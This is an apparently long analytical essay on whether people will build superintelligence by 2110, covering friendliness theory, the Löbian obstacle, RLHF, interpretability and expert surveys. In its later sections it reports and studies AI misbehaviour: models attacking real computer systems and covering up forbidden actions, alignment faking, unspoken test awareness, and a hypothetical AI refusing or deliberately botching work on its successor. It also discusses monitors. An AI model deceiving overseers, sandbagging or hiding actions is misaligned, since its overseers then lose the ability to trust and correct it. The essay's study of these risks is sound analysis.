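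Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong, argued in 2011 for making people smarter before building AI. He thought humans were at best barely smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if building a friendly one required exactly the same ability. He expected the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident to rise and then fall with the builders' intelligence, because people of low ability would build nothing and people of very high ability would build what they intended.

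Wei Dai therefore gave present-day humans a low chance of building Friendly AI, even with unlimited money. He wanted to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and to try to delay significant AI work until they had grown up. He thought that even if this ended in disaster, human values would be more likely to have some influence on the future. He had heard that another proponent sent a paper about the strategy to two dozen people, most of whom agreed or nearly agreed.

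Yudkowsky had rejected this strategy in 2006, partly because he thought AI would be easier to build than an enhanced human brain, just as a 747 is easier to build than a giant bird. He also argued that scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer would take more computing power than AI needs. Upgrading the scan would require a detailed understanding of how the brain produces intelligence, and even small disturbances can drive a brain insane. He feared that regulators would forbid the experiments, and noted that even geniuses take years to learn their trade. He thought waiting for amplification could be fatal if AI was easier, while working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm even if AI turned out to be much harder.

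Wei Dai replied that a Friendly AI project could do harm. If amplification and unfriendly AI are about equally hard and Friendly AI is much harder, such a project takes resources away from amplification and makes unfriendly AI more likely to come first.

Both of them worried that unenhanced researchers could build the dangerous kind of AI. If such researchers couldn't, there would be no reason to hold AI back while a generation of children grew up, and no race for a Friendly AI project to lose. Neither offered much evidence on whether they could. Unenhanced researchers do have a head start, since a child selected as an embryo in 2026 would not be a thirty-year-old scientist until about 2056. Even if enhanced researchers built superintelligence first, that wouldn't show that unenhanced ones would have failed.

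### What evolution managed without a designer

A better-developed argument compares human engineers with natural selection. Chalmers sets it out in three steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, humans can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, they will.

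Evolution produced intelligence without foresight and without aiming for it. Engineers can aim for it, learn from a failure without repeating it, and borrow good ideas from unrelated designs. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Chalmers added the clause about miracles to make clear that an opponent must say evolution had supernatural help, relied on something nobody can reproduce, or was extraordinarily lucky. He claimed only a prima facie case, and conceded that every approach to AI so far had proved surprisingly difficult. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, so his argument, even if successful, would not establish the century claim.

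*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) takes seriously the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. Anyone able to think about evolution must live on one of those planets, and will see that evolution succeeded there, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Because of this observation selection effect, evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that the task was easy.

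How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. The question is what probability she should then give to heads.

The Self-Sampling Assumption tells people to reason as if chance had picked them from all the observers of their kind who exist. Someone picked that way is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and has a 1 per cent chance of it if the coin landed tails, so

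P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's own existence is evidence for possibilities that contain more people. On this view, she should have thought tails a hundred times more likely than heads before she saw her room number. Seeing the number exactly cancels that advantage, so the odds are even.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the possibility that human intelligence evolved by luck hardly weakens the evolutionary argument, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like present-day humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against intelligence evolving easily. Many people would distrust the assumption because it leads to such confidence with almost no evidence about the world. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the objection about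 luck stands, and answering it requires evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced.

The selection effect guarantees that every step on the way to humans happened once, but not that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Getting from simple nerves to a clever animal was therefore probably not a fluke, unless the common ancestor had some lucky feature that all these branches inherited.

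The evidence is thinner before and after that stretch. Nervous systems evolved only once, and no other surviving species has reached the human level, perhaps partly because humans drove their closest relatives to extinction and took over the role of dominant tool-user.

The timing provides another clue. Suppose evolution had to get through n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among similar planets where intelligence does appear in time, the share where it appears at least as early as it did here is

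(4.5 / 5.6)^n.

For seven steps, this probability is about a fifth. For a hundred steps, it is about one in three billion, so humans appeared with far too much time left for their history to contain a hundred hard steps. Under the same model, more than one hard step is unlikely to have happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. The timing isn't wholly favourable, however. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence were very easy to evolve, it should have appeared much sooner.

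Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't defeat it. The inference that engineers can do what evolution did still needs separate support. If engineers tried to simulate evolution on a computer, even a century of Moore's law wouldn't supply enough computing power without enormous gains in efficiency. If they relied on cleverer methods, the argument would need evidence that researchers are good at finding such methods, which the history of life doesn't provide. The argument gives good reason to think that general intelligence isn't absurdly hard to find, but much less reason to think that people will find it.

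Even if evolution was extremely lucky, people can now try to copy what it produced. Chalmers similarly argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that copying the brain would take a very long time. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human abilities by 2045. Their main objection, which they called the "complexity brake", was that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they get into a natural system. They therefore expected progress to slow down, whereas Kurzweil's forecast required it to speed up. They also held that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep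 scientific understanding of cognition.

A complete scan of a brain wouldn't provide that understanding. Allen and Greaves, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, compared such a scan to a full diagram of a bird's anatomy, which isn't enough to simulate the bird's flight because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, separates three routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen's argument holds only if none of them succeeds by 2045. AI Impacts found his claims too qualitative to show this, because slow progress on a large task may still finish it by a given date. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, and 2110 is 65 years later than the deadline they were disputing.

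A more basic reply is that the builders don't need to understand what they build. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave the example of scanning technology, which lets people simulate systems they can't explain. That example is weak against Allen and Greaves, because their bird comparison was meant to show that scans aren't enough.

Search is a much better approach than trying to explain a finished brain, because neither natural selection nor training requires anyone to understand what it produces. The complexity brake slows attempts at explanation, but it has much less effect on building something complicated by trial and correction, as long as there is a way to tell which attempts are better.

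*Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion from the time, mentions Allen's example of something AI couldn't do, inferring that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that by the time AI could do this, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have been able to make such inferences for years. Their developers didn't write a rule about tightrope walkers or need to discover first how human brains make the inference.

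Yudkowsky underestimated the same method. In his 2006 chapter, he wrote that some early researchers had expected intelligence from layered neural networks trained by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. He thought their wishful thinking was closer to alchemy than to civil engineering. Today's leading systems are such networks, trained with far more data and computing power than those researchers had. He was right, however, that people might assemble a powerful AI without deeply understanding how it works.

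### How far the record to 2026 settles the matter

Unenhanced people built today's AI systems in about seventy years, counting from the start of the field in the 1950s, and for most of that time AI contributed almost nothing to the research. This is better evidence than evolution provides, partly because people would still have been here to notice if AI research had failed, so there is no comparable selection effect.

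Present systems still fall short of one that could continue the research alone. In Lifland and colleagues' model, AI still lags behind the best people in research taste, and training may be slow to close that gap because the value of a research direction can take years to become clear. If a complexity brake operates anywhere, research taste is a likely place. The limit on recent hard steps in evolution is only partly comforting, because a single hard step could hold up a field for a long time.

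But ordinary humans would prove incapable only if the obstacle lay just beyond what they have already achieved and could stop thousands of well-equipped researchers, with AI helping them, until 2110. That seems unlikely. A probability above 0.9 is reasonable if the premise only requires people to build a system that can take over the research. The record gives much less support to a stricter version, in which people choose the questions and could carry on alone until they reach superintelligence. That version may never be properly tested, since a company with a SAR would have little reason to keep slower researchers in charge.

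## What a friendliness theory is and whether building superintelligence requires one

Even capable researchers could fail to build a superintelligence if doing so required a theory that nobody had worked out. The claim that they could build one within a century assumes that they don't need a friendliness theory to do it. That isn't obvious, because people at the Singularity Institute expected parts of the theory to help build the AI as well as make it safe.

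### What the institute wanted from the theory

Nobody at the institute finished a friendliness theory, but its writers broadly agreed that one would need a specification of human values, a way to keep an AI's goals the same while the AI rewrote itself, and a decision theory for an agent that can reason about its own workings.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as a way to choose the AI's values. In his example, someone wants a diamond that is in box B but believes it is in box A. That person will ask for box A, but in a clear sense wants box B. CEV extends this idea to everything people want. An AI would work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agreed. Nobody would have to write a list of human values, which would almost certainly leave something out. But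 Yudkowsky gave no procedure for computing the answer, and nobody knows whether the extrapolated wishes of billions of people would agree on much.

Alignment researchers still use the idea for comparisons. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote that choosing between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and that of a median human was a close call, but that he would probably pick Claude's. Nobody can compute either CEV, so his choice rests on his impression of the model's character.

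An AI that can rewrite itself will usually have a reason to keep its goals. Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because the Gandhi who is deciding doesn't want anyone killed. But the AI must also be able to tell which changes are safe. Suppose it acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goals, and it wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on the general principle that whatever T proves is true. If □φ means "T proves φ", the AI needs to prove

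□φ → φ

for every statement φ that the successor might act on. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. A consistent T therefore can't establish the principle in general, and the AI can't approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. The AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but then every generation could prove less than the one before. They found partial remedies but no full solution.

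The decision theory raises a related difficulty. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as standing outside the world it acts on, but an AI that can read its own code is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose such an AI chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves that it will take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. The AI therefore takes the five, which makes the proof correct. Another problem arises when an AI has copies. Two identical programs in identical situations will make the same choice, so an AI that treats its copy's choice as already fixed may do worse than one that takes the connection into account.

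Both problems are about how a mind should reason and don't depend on what it should want, so people at the institute could hope that solving them would help with building an AI at all.

### Methods without a proof

Developers today use several methods to make AI systems behave well, and none of them comes with a proof. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r. It sets the scores so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

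P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores two points more than B, for instance, the network predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. This method takes the place of a specification of human values, but the ratings are only as good as the raters' judgement, and they cover only the situations that come up in training.

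Anthropic also trains Claude with a constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. It comes closer to specifying values than ratings do, and people can read and criticise it. But it is in ordinary language, and the training procedure determines how it affects the model. A friendliness theory would have to explain why the model ends up with the goals the document describes, and why those goals would last.

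Such methods are making measurable progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and kept trying to improve the model's scores on safety tests. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents worked only on failures that public tests can already measure. A 4.7-fold increase in size is also small compared with the gap between today's models and a superintelligence, which a theory would have to cover.

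A method can also pass its tests without doing what its designers intended. Some developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

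Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses. Developers can try to read a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, as well as its answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means.

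### The exchange of 2013

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala questioned on LessWrong whether the institute's plan was feasible. As they described it, the institute would complete the theory and then use it to build a safe AI before anyone else built an AI of any kind. They expected the institute to lose this race to a team that was willing to use imperfect rules of thumb and was not slowed by safety constraints.

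They also reported the opposite hope, which Fox had heard from people at the institute. These people thought that safety couldn't be added to a finished AI, so research on friendliness had to settle basic questions about the AI's design. Others building AI would have to settle many of the same questions, so a team that had the theory would be ahead. Yudkowsky seems to have thought this way for some time. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, recalled a phone call from around 2008 in which Yudkowsky asked whether he would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said he would, which ruled out working together. Yudkowsky had remarked that with the right logic, building an AI that could improve itself to a superhuman level might take only a year.

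Fox and Sotala doubted that the theory would provide much of a lead, because a working AI would have to differ greatly from any mathematical ideal. They cited AIXI, whose practical versions are toys. Even if the theory had provided a lead, a rival could have copied the parts about reasoning and ignored the part about human values. The theory would then have made superintelligence easier to build for everyone, including people who didn't care about friendliness.

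Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures for the messy systems that they expected to come first. Suppose the institute has a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, or a 40 per cent chance of achieving something that is 40 per cent safe. The chances of a good outcome are then

0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16,

so the imperfect approach is better.

Yudkowsky replied that the estimate of 40 per cent safety was an illusion. He had seen many safety ideas whose inventors gave them about that chance of working, and he thought the real chance was zero. His main reason was that an AI might modify itself a billion times on the way to superintelligence. If each modification has its own independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, even a very small chance will add up to near-certainty. A chance of p per modification leaves the goals intact after n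 modifications with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If each modification carries a 0.1 per cent risk of changing the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 10,000 modifications is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. The chance would fall to a half after 693 modifications. For the goals to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 10,000, the AI would have to keep the risk below about one in 95,000 per modification. For a billion modifications, the limit would be about one in 9.5 billion.

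If Yudkowsky was right, the second product in Fox and Sotala's comparison falls from 0.16 to about 0.00002, which strongly favors the theory. He pointed out that a computer chip follows its instructions very reliably, so an AI might be able to check each change by exact methods that don't add a new risk every time, though he didn't promise perfect safety.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on the risks being independent and constant. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI's method of checking changes has a fatal flaw, and it otherwise works every time, the total risk is 10 per cent however many changes the AI makes. The AI might also get better at checking as it improves. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by a hundredth of its value with each change, the risks add up to only about 10 per cent, even over unlimited changes. Backups would help as well. If somebody caught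 and reversed 99 out of every 100 corruptions, the goals would survive 10,000 changes about nine times in ten.

The number of modifications matters too. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that rewrites its own code over and over. Companies now train each generation of models and test it before release, and twenty generations at a 0.1 per cent risk each would leave a 98 per cent chance of survival. But 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of acquiring bad goals that nobody noticed, the chance of getting through twenty would be 36 per cent. The process will also become more like the one Yudkowsky described if AI systems take over designing their successors and people stop checking each step.

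None of this makes superintelligence harder to build. An AI whose goals have changed can still become more capable, and a team can proceed without solving that problem. Yudkowsky was disputing whether an AI built with imperfect safety measures would be friendly. He gave no reason to doubt that a team without the theory could build superintelligence first.

### Whether a proof has to come first

At about the same time, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, was asking AI researchers whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve general intelligence. Michael Littman, an expert on reinforcement learning, said no, because he didn't think it was possible. He observed that humans aren't provably friendly either, though people have had thousands of years of practice negotiating with each other.

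Demski also said no. He thought the aim should be to reduce risk, and that a proof might be impossible or might not be the best way to do that. He also argued that people can't finish designing a safe system until they know something about how to build intelligence. He favoured thinking about safety along the way without letting progress stall.

Both answers support the view that capability can come before the theory. If Littman was right that a proof is impossible, people will either build superintelligence without one or never build it. If Demski was right that the theory depends on discoveries that also make AI more capable, the people who make those discoveries will probably be able to use them before the theory is finished. Neither man showed that building an AI without a proof would be safe.

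### Steam engines and the fission bomb

Engineers have often built things long before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt had made the design far more efficient by the 1770s. Sadi Carnot did not publish until 1824 his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it reduces pain.

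The fission bomb was developed in the opposite order. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Governments spent enormous sums on separating uranium-235 only after such calculations.

The two cases differ in what an inventor gets from partial success. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, and an inventor can see whether a change makes it pump more. A bomb doesn't reward tinkering in this way. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, a single fission leads to about

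k^n

fissions in the nth generation. After 80 generations, this is about 0.0002 for k = 0.9, about 2,000 for k = 1.1 and about 10^24 for k = 2. Somebody who piled up uranium without a theory would have seen nothing that resembled a weak bomb, and nobody would have paid for the attempt.

AI is much more like the steam engine. Developers can measure the loss after every training step, so they can tell whether a change has helped, and companies can sell a mediocre model while they work on a better one. In this way developers went from programs that could barely finish a paragraph to one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, without a general theory of intelligence or a friendliness theory.

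Even the atomic bomb is a weak precedent for needing a friendliness theory, because its builders had to understand fission but not how to prevent nuclear war. Similarly, if the final steps to superintelligence require a theory of intelligence, the builders may still not need an account of human values.

### How far anyone can explain the networks

Researchers have been trying to explain how neural networks work after building them, much as Carnot tried to explain steam engines already in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal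 activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. It gave up what Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on problems with more immediate uses. So people at two of the leading developers, with full access to the models, still can't fully explain how they work. The task may also be getting harder because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read.

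Some researchers doubt that a full explanation is so far away. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that research has made plenty of progress towards simple and accurate descriptions of the circuits inside networks. Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the field misread the evidence that led many researchers to believe, for years, that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a preliminary check of a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90 per cent of what its neurons respond to has one main purpose, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remains unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its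 most generous measure.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Knowing what individual neurons do is still a long way from knowing how billions of parameters together produce a decision. Shone and Dunlap also find neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, but report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. If Cammarata is right, people may well get a good theory of how networks work, but only after building the networks, so the theory wasn't necessary for building them. It also wouldn't be a friendliness theory, since it would reveal what goals a model has without explaining how to choose good ones or keep them stable.

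### Whether useful AI has to be aligned

The record so far might mislead if alignment has been part of the progress all along. A company can't sell an assistant that ignores what its customers ask for. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, so alignment work had improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that some banks and operators of safety-critical systems avoid AI because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour, so developers who solve the problem stand to gain customers. If this continues, every increase in capability will require a matching improvement in alignment, and nobody will reach superintelligence without learning how to align it.

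The argument is strongest for long projects. An AI that loses track of its purpose after an hour can't run a research project for a year. A system that could take over AI research would have to work reliably for long periods with little supervision, which seems close to having stable goals.

But being useful under supervision is a weaker property than being friendly. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous inputs, which are situations where an AI could succeed in going rogue. Getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs is the first of his four steps. Developers must also make sure that the AI isn't pretending to be aligned, learn enough about how its behaviour generalises to be confident that it will follow instructions on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Customers pay for the first step,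 but they can't easily tell whether a developer has taken the others, because the AI will behave well in ordinary use either way.

Bayes' rule shows how little ordinary good behaviour may reveal. Let H be the hypothesis that an AI wants to help people and S the hypothesis that it only wants high scores from its supervisors. After someone observes good behaviour E under supervision,

P(H | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | S)] × [P(H) / P(S)].

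If the AI is clever enough to know what its supervisors want, E is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the fraction in square brackets on the left is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. A less capable AI that was only pursuing high scores would sometimes slip up, so its good behaviour would be better evidence. The test therefore becomes less informative as the AI becomes more capable.

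Hubinger's view fits this reply. He considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from the steam engine near the easy end, through the Apollo programme, to the harder P versus NP problem. If developers only have to correct bad behaviour they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine. He thinks there is little evidence yet to rule out the Apollo level, because people can still check most of what current models do.

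Companies also continue to sell AI systems that misbehave a lot, because the systems are useful. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. An AI also doesn't need good values to be reliable on a long project. It could pursue a research goal steadily for a year without caring about anything else.

The lack of a theory could still hold up progress in one way. An AI with its own goals would face the same problem as its makers, because a more capable successor might not share those goals. If the AI understood this, it might refuse to help build one, or do the work badly on purpose. But its makers could train it to cooperate, or they could use less independent systems, and the AI might accept small changes that it could check. This obstacle would prevent superintelligence within a century only if it stopped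 every developer until 2110. If superintelligence is possible and people are capable of reaching it, the chance that they can do so without a friendliness theory is probably about 0.95.

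## What surveys, base rates and past forecasts say about a century

Even if people can build a superintelligence without a theory of friendliness, they may not do it by 2110. We can judge this by studying how fast computing power and budgets are growing and algorithms are improving. A cruder way is to leave the technology aside, ask experts for dates and check how accurate past forecasts were. We can also use base rates, meaning how often comparable efforts succeed.

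### Expert surveys up to 2013

Survey answers depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of artificial intelligence research, 123 people said when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent chose "more than 50 years" and the same share chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave machines an even chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report both polls, and a larger one of their own, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

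Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming science continued without major disruption. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of that point. The table gives the median answers.

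| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level machines | 90 per cent chance | Superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
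| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

Taken at face value, the last row favours the century claim. A 90 per cent chance by 2075, followed by a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years, gives

0.90 × 0.75 = 0.68

by 2105. This is slightly low, because it ignores the possibility that human-level machines arrive after 2075 and superintelligence follows quickly. The most-cited authors were less confident about the second step, and their answers give only 0.45 by 2100.

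The sample probably leans towards early dates, since 42 per cent of the replies came from people at the conferences on general AI, who had chosen to attend because they took the idea seriously. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 16.5 per cent did when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90 per cent. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for that question moves to about the 60th percentile of the dates given.

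The respondents also had no clear view of which approaches would work. When asked which might contribute most, 48 per cent picked cognitive science and only 40 per cent picked artificial neural networks, which all of today's leading systems use.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading machine-learning venues, receiving 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In separate questions, it asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

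The date for machines taking over every occupation is 69 years after the date for machines beating people at every task, and it falls just outside the century. It should be no later, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That can't be the whole explanation, because AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The questions probably also made respondents think of different things. Before asking about all occupations, the questionnaire asked about particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then about an occupation that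 would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is very hard to automate will tend to give a late date. "Every task" is more abstract, and a respondent may think mainly of tasks that computers already do fairly well.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and asked others for its probability by a given year. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, such effects can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

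The estimates also changed greatly between surveys that used very similar wording. From 2022 to 2023, the estimated date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. A shift of nearly half a century in one year suggests that researchers did not hold firm views about the date. Still, even when asked about occupations, which produced the later estimate, researchers in 2023 gave nearly an even chance of full automation by 2110.

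### The 2026 panel

A newer survey has much the same median as the 2023 result for tasks, but that median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views in April and May 2026 of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their conditional median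 was 2047.

The condition removes exactly the doubt that matters for the century claim. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving this century, but would probably arrive around 2050 if it did, contributes "2050" to the median. To undo the condition, let F(t) be the chance of arrival by year t given that AGI comes this century. The overall chance is then

P(by year t) = 0.8 × F(t).

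That gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, reaching one half in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but 2057 is a fairer summary of the experts' views than 2050.

The other 20 per cent may include people who think AGI is impossible or will take more than 74 years, and people who expect a war or a ban to stop the work. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to ignore possible disruption. If the panel did not ignore it, multiplying its 80 per cent by a separate probability that nothing stops the work would count some of the risk of disruption twice.

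The panel forecast whether most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The blogger titotal criticised this kind of question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The answers mix a forecast about AI with a forecast about people. A panelist who expects colleagues to keep finding faults in a system that already meets the definition will give a later date for agreement than for the system itself.

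The results also depend on who is asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work, and often to invest, where success would matter most. Similarly, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders* argued that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so polling these leaders will understate the range of opinion.

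*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a shift in a group's median may only reflect a change in who answered. Following the same people over time avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individuals can also change direction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, decades ahead of the panel's date for AGI.

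### Seventy years without success

Suppose someone knew nothing about AI except that people had been trying to build a human-level machine since 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, and had not succeeded by 2026. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such cases. Each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Long runs of failure make high values of p less believable. After n years of failure, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next m years cancels most of the terms and leaves

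P(success within m years) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With 70 failures and 100 years to go, the estimated chance of success is 1 − 71/171, or about 58 per cent. For the 84 years left until 2110, it is about 54 per cent.

The result depends on when the count begins. Someone who starts with Pascal's mechanical calculator in 1642 has 384 years of failure and gets 21 per cent for the next century. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when a large neural network won an important image-recognition contest, has only 14 years and gets 87 per cent. Starting in 1956 is reasonable, but the arithmetic doesn't justify that choice.

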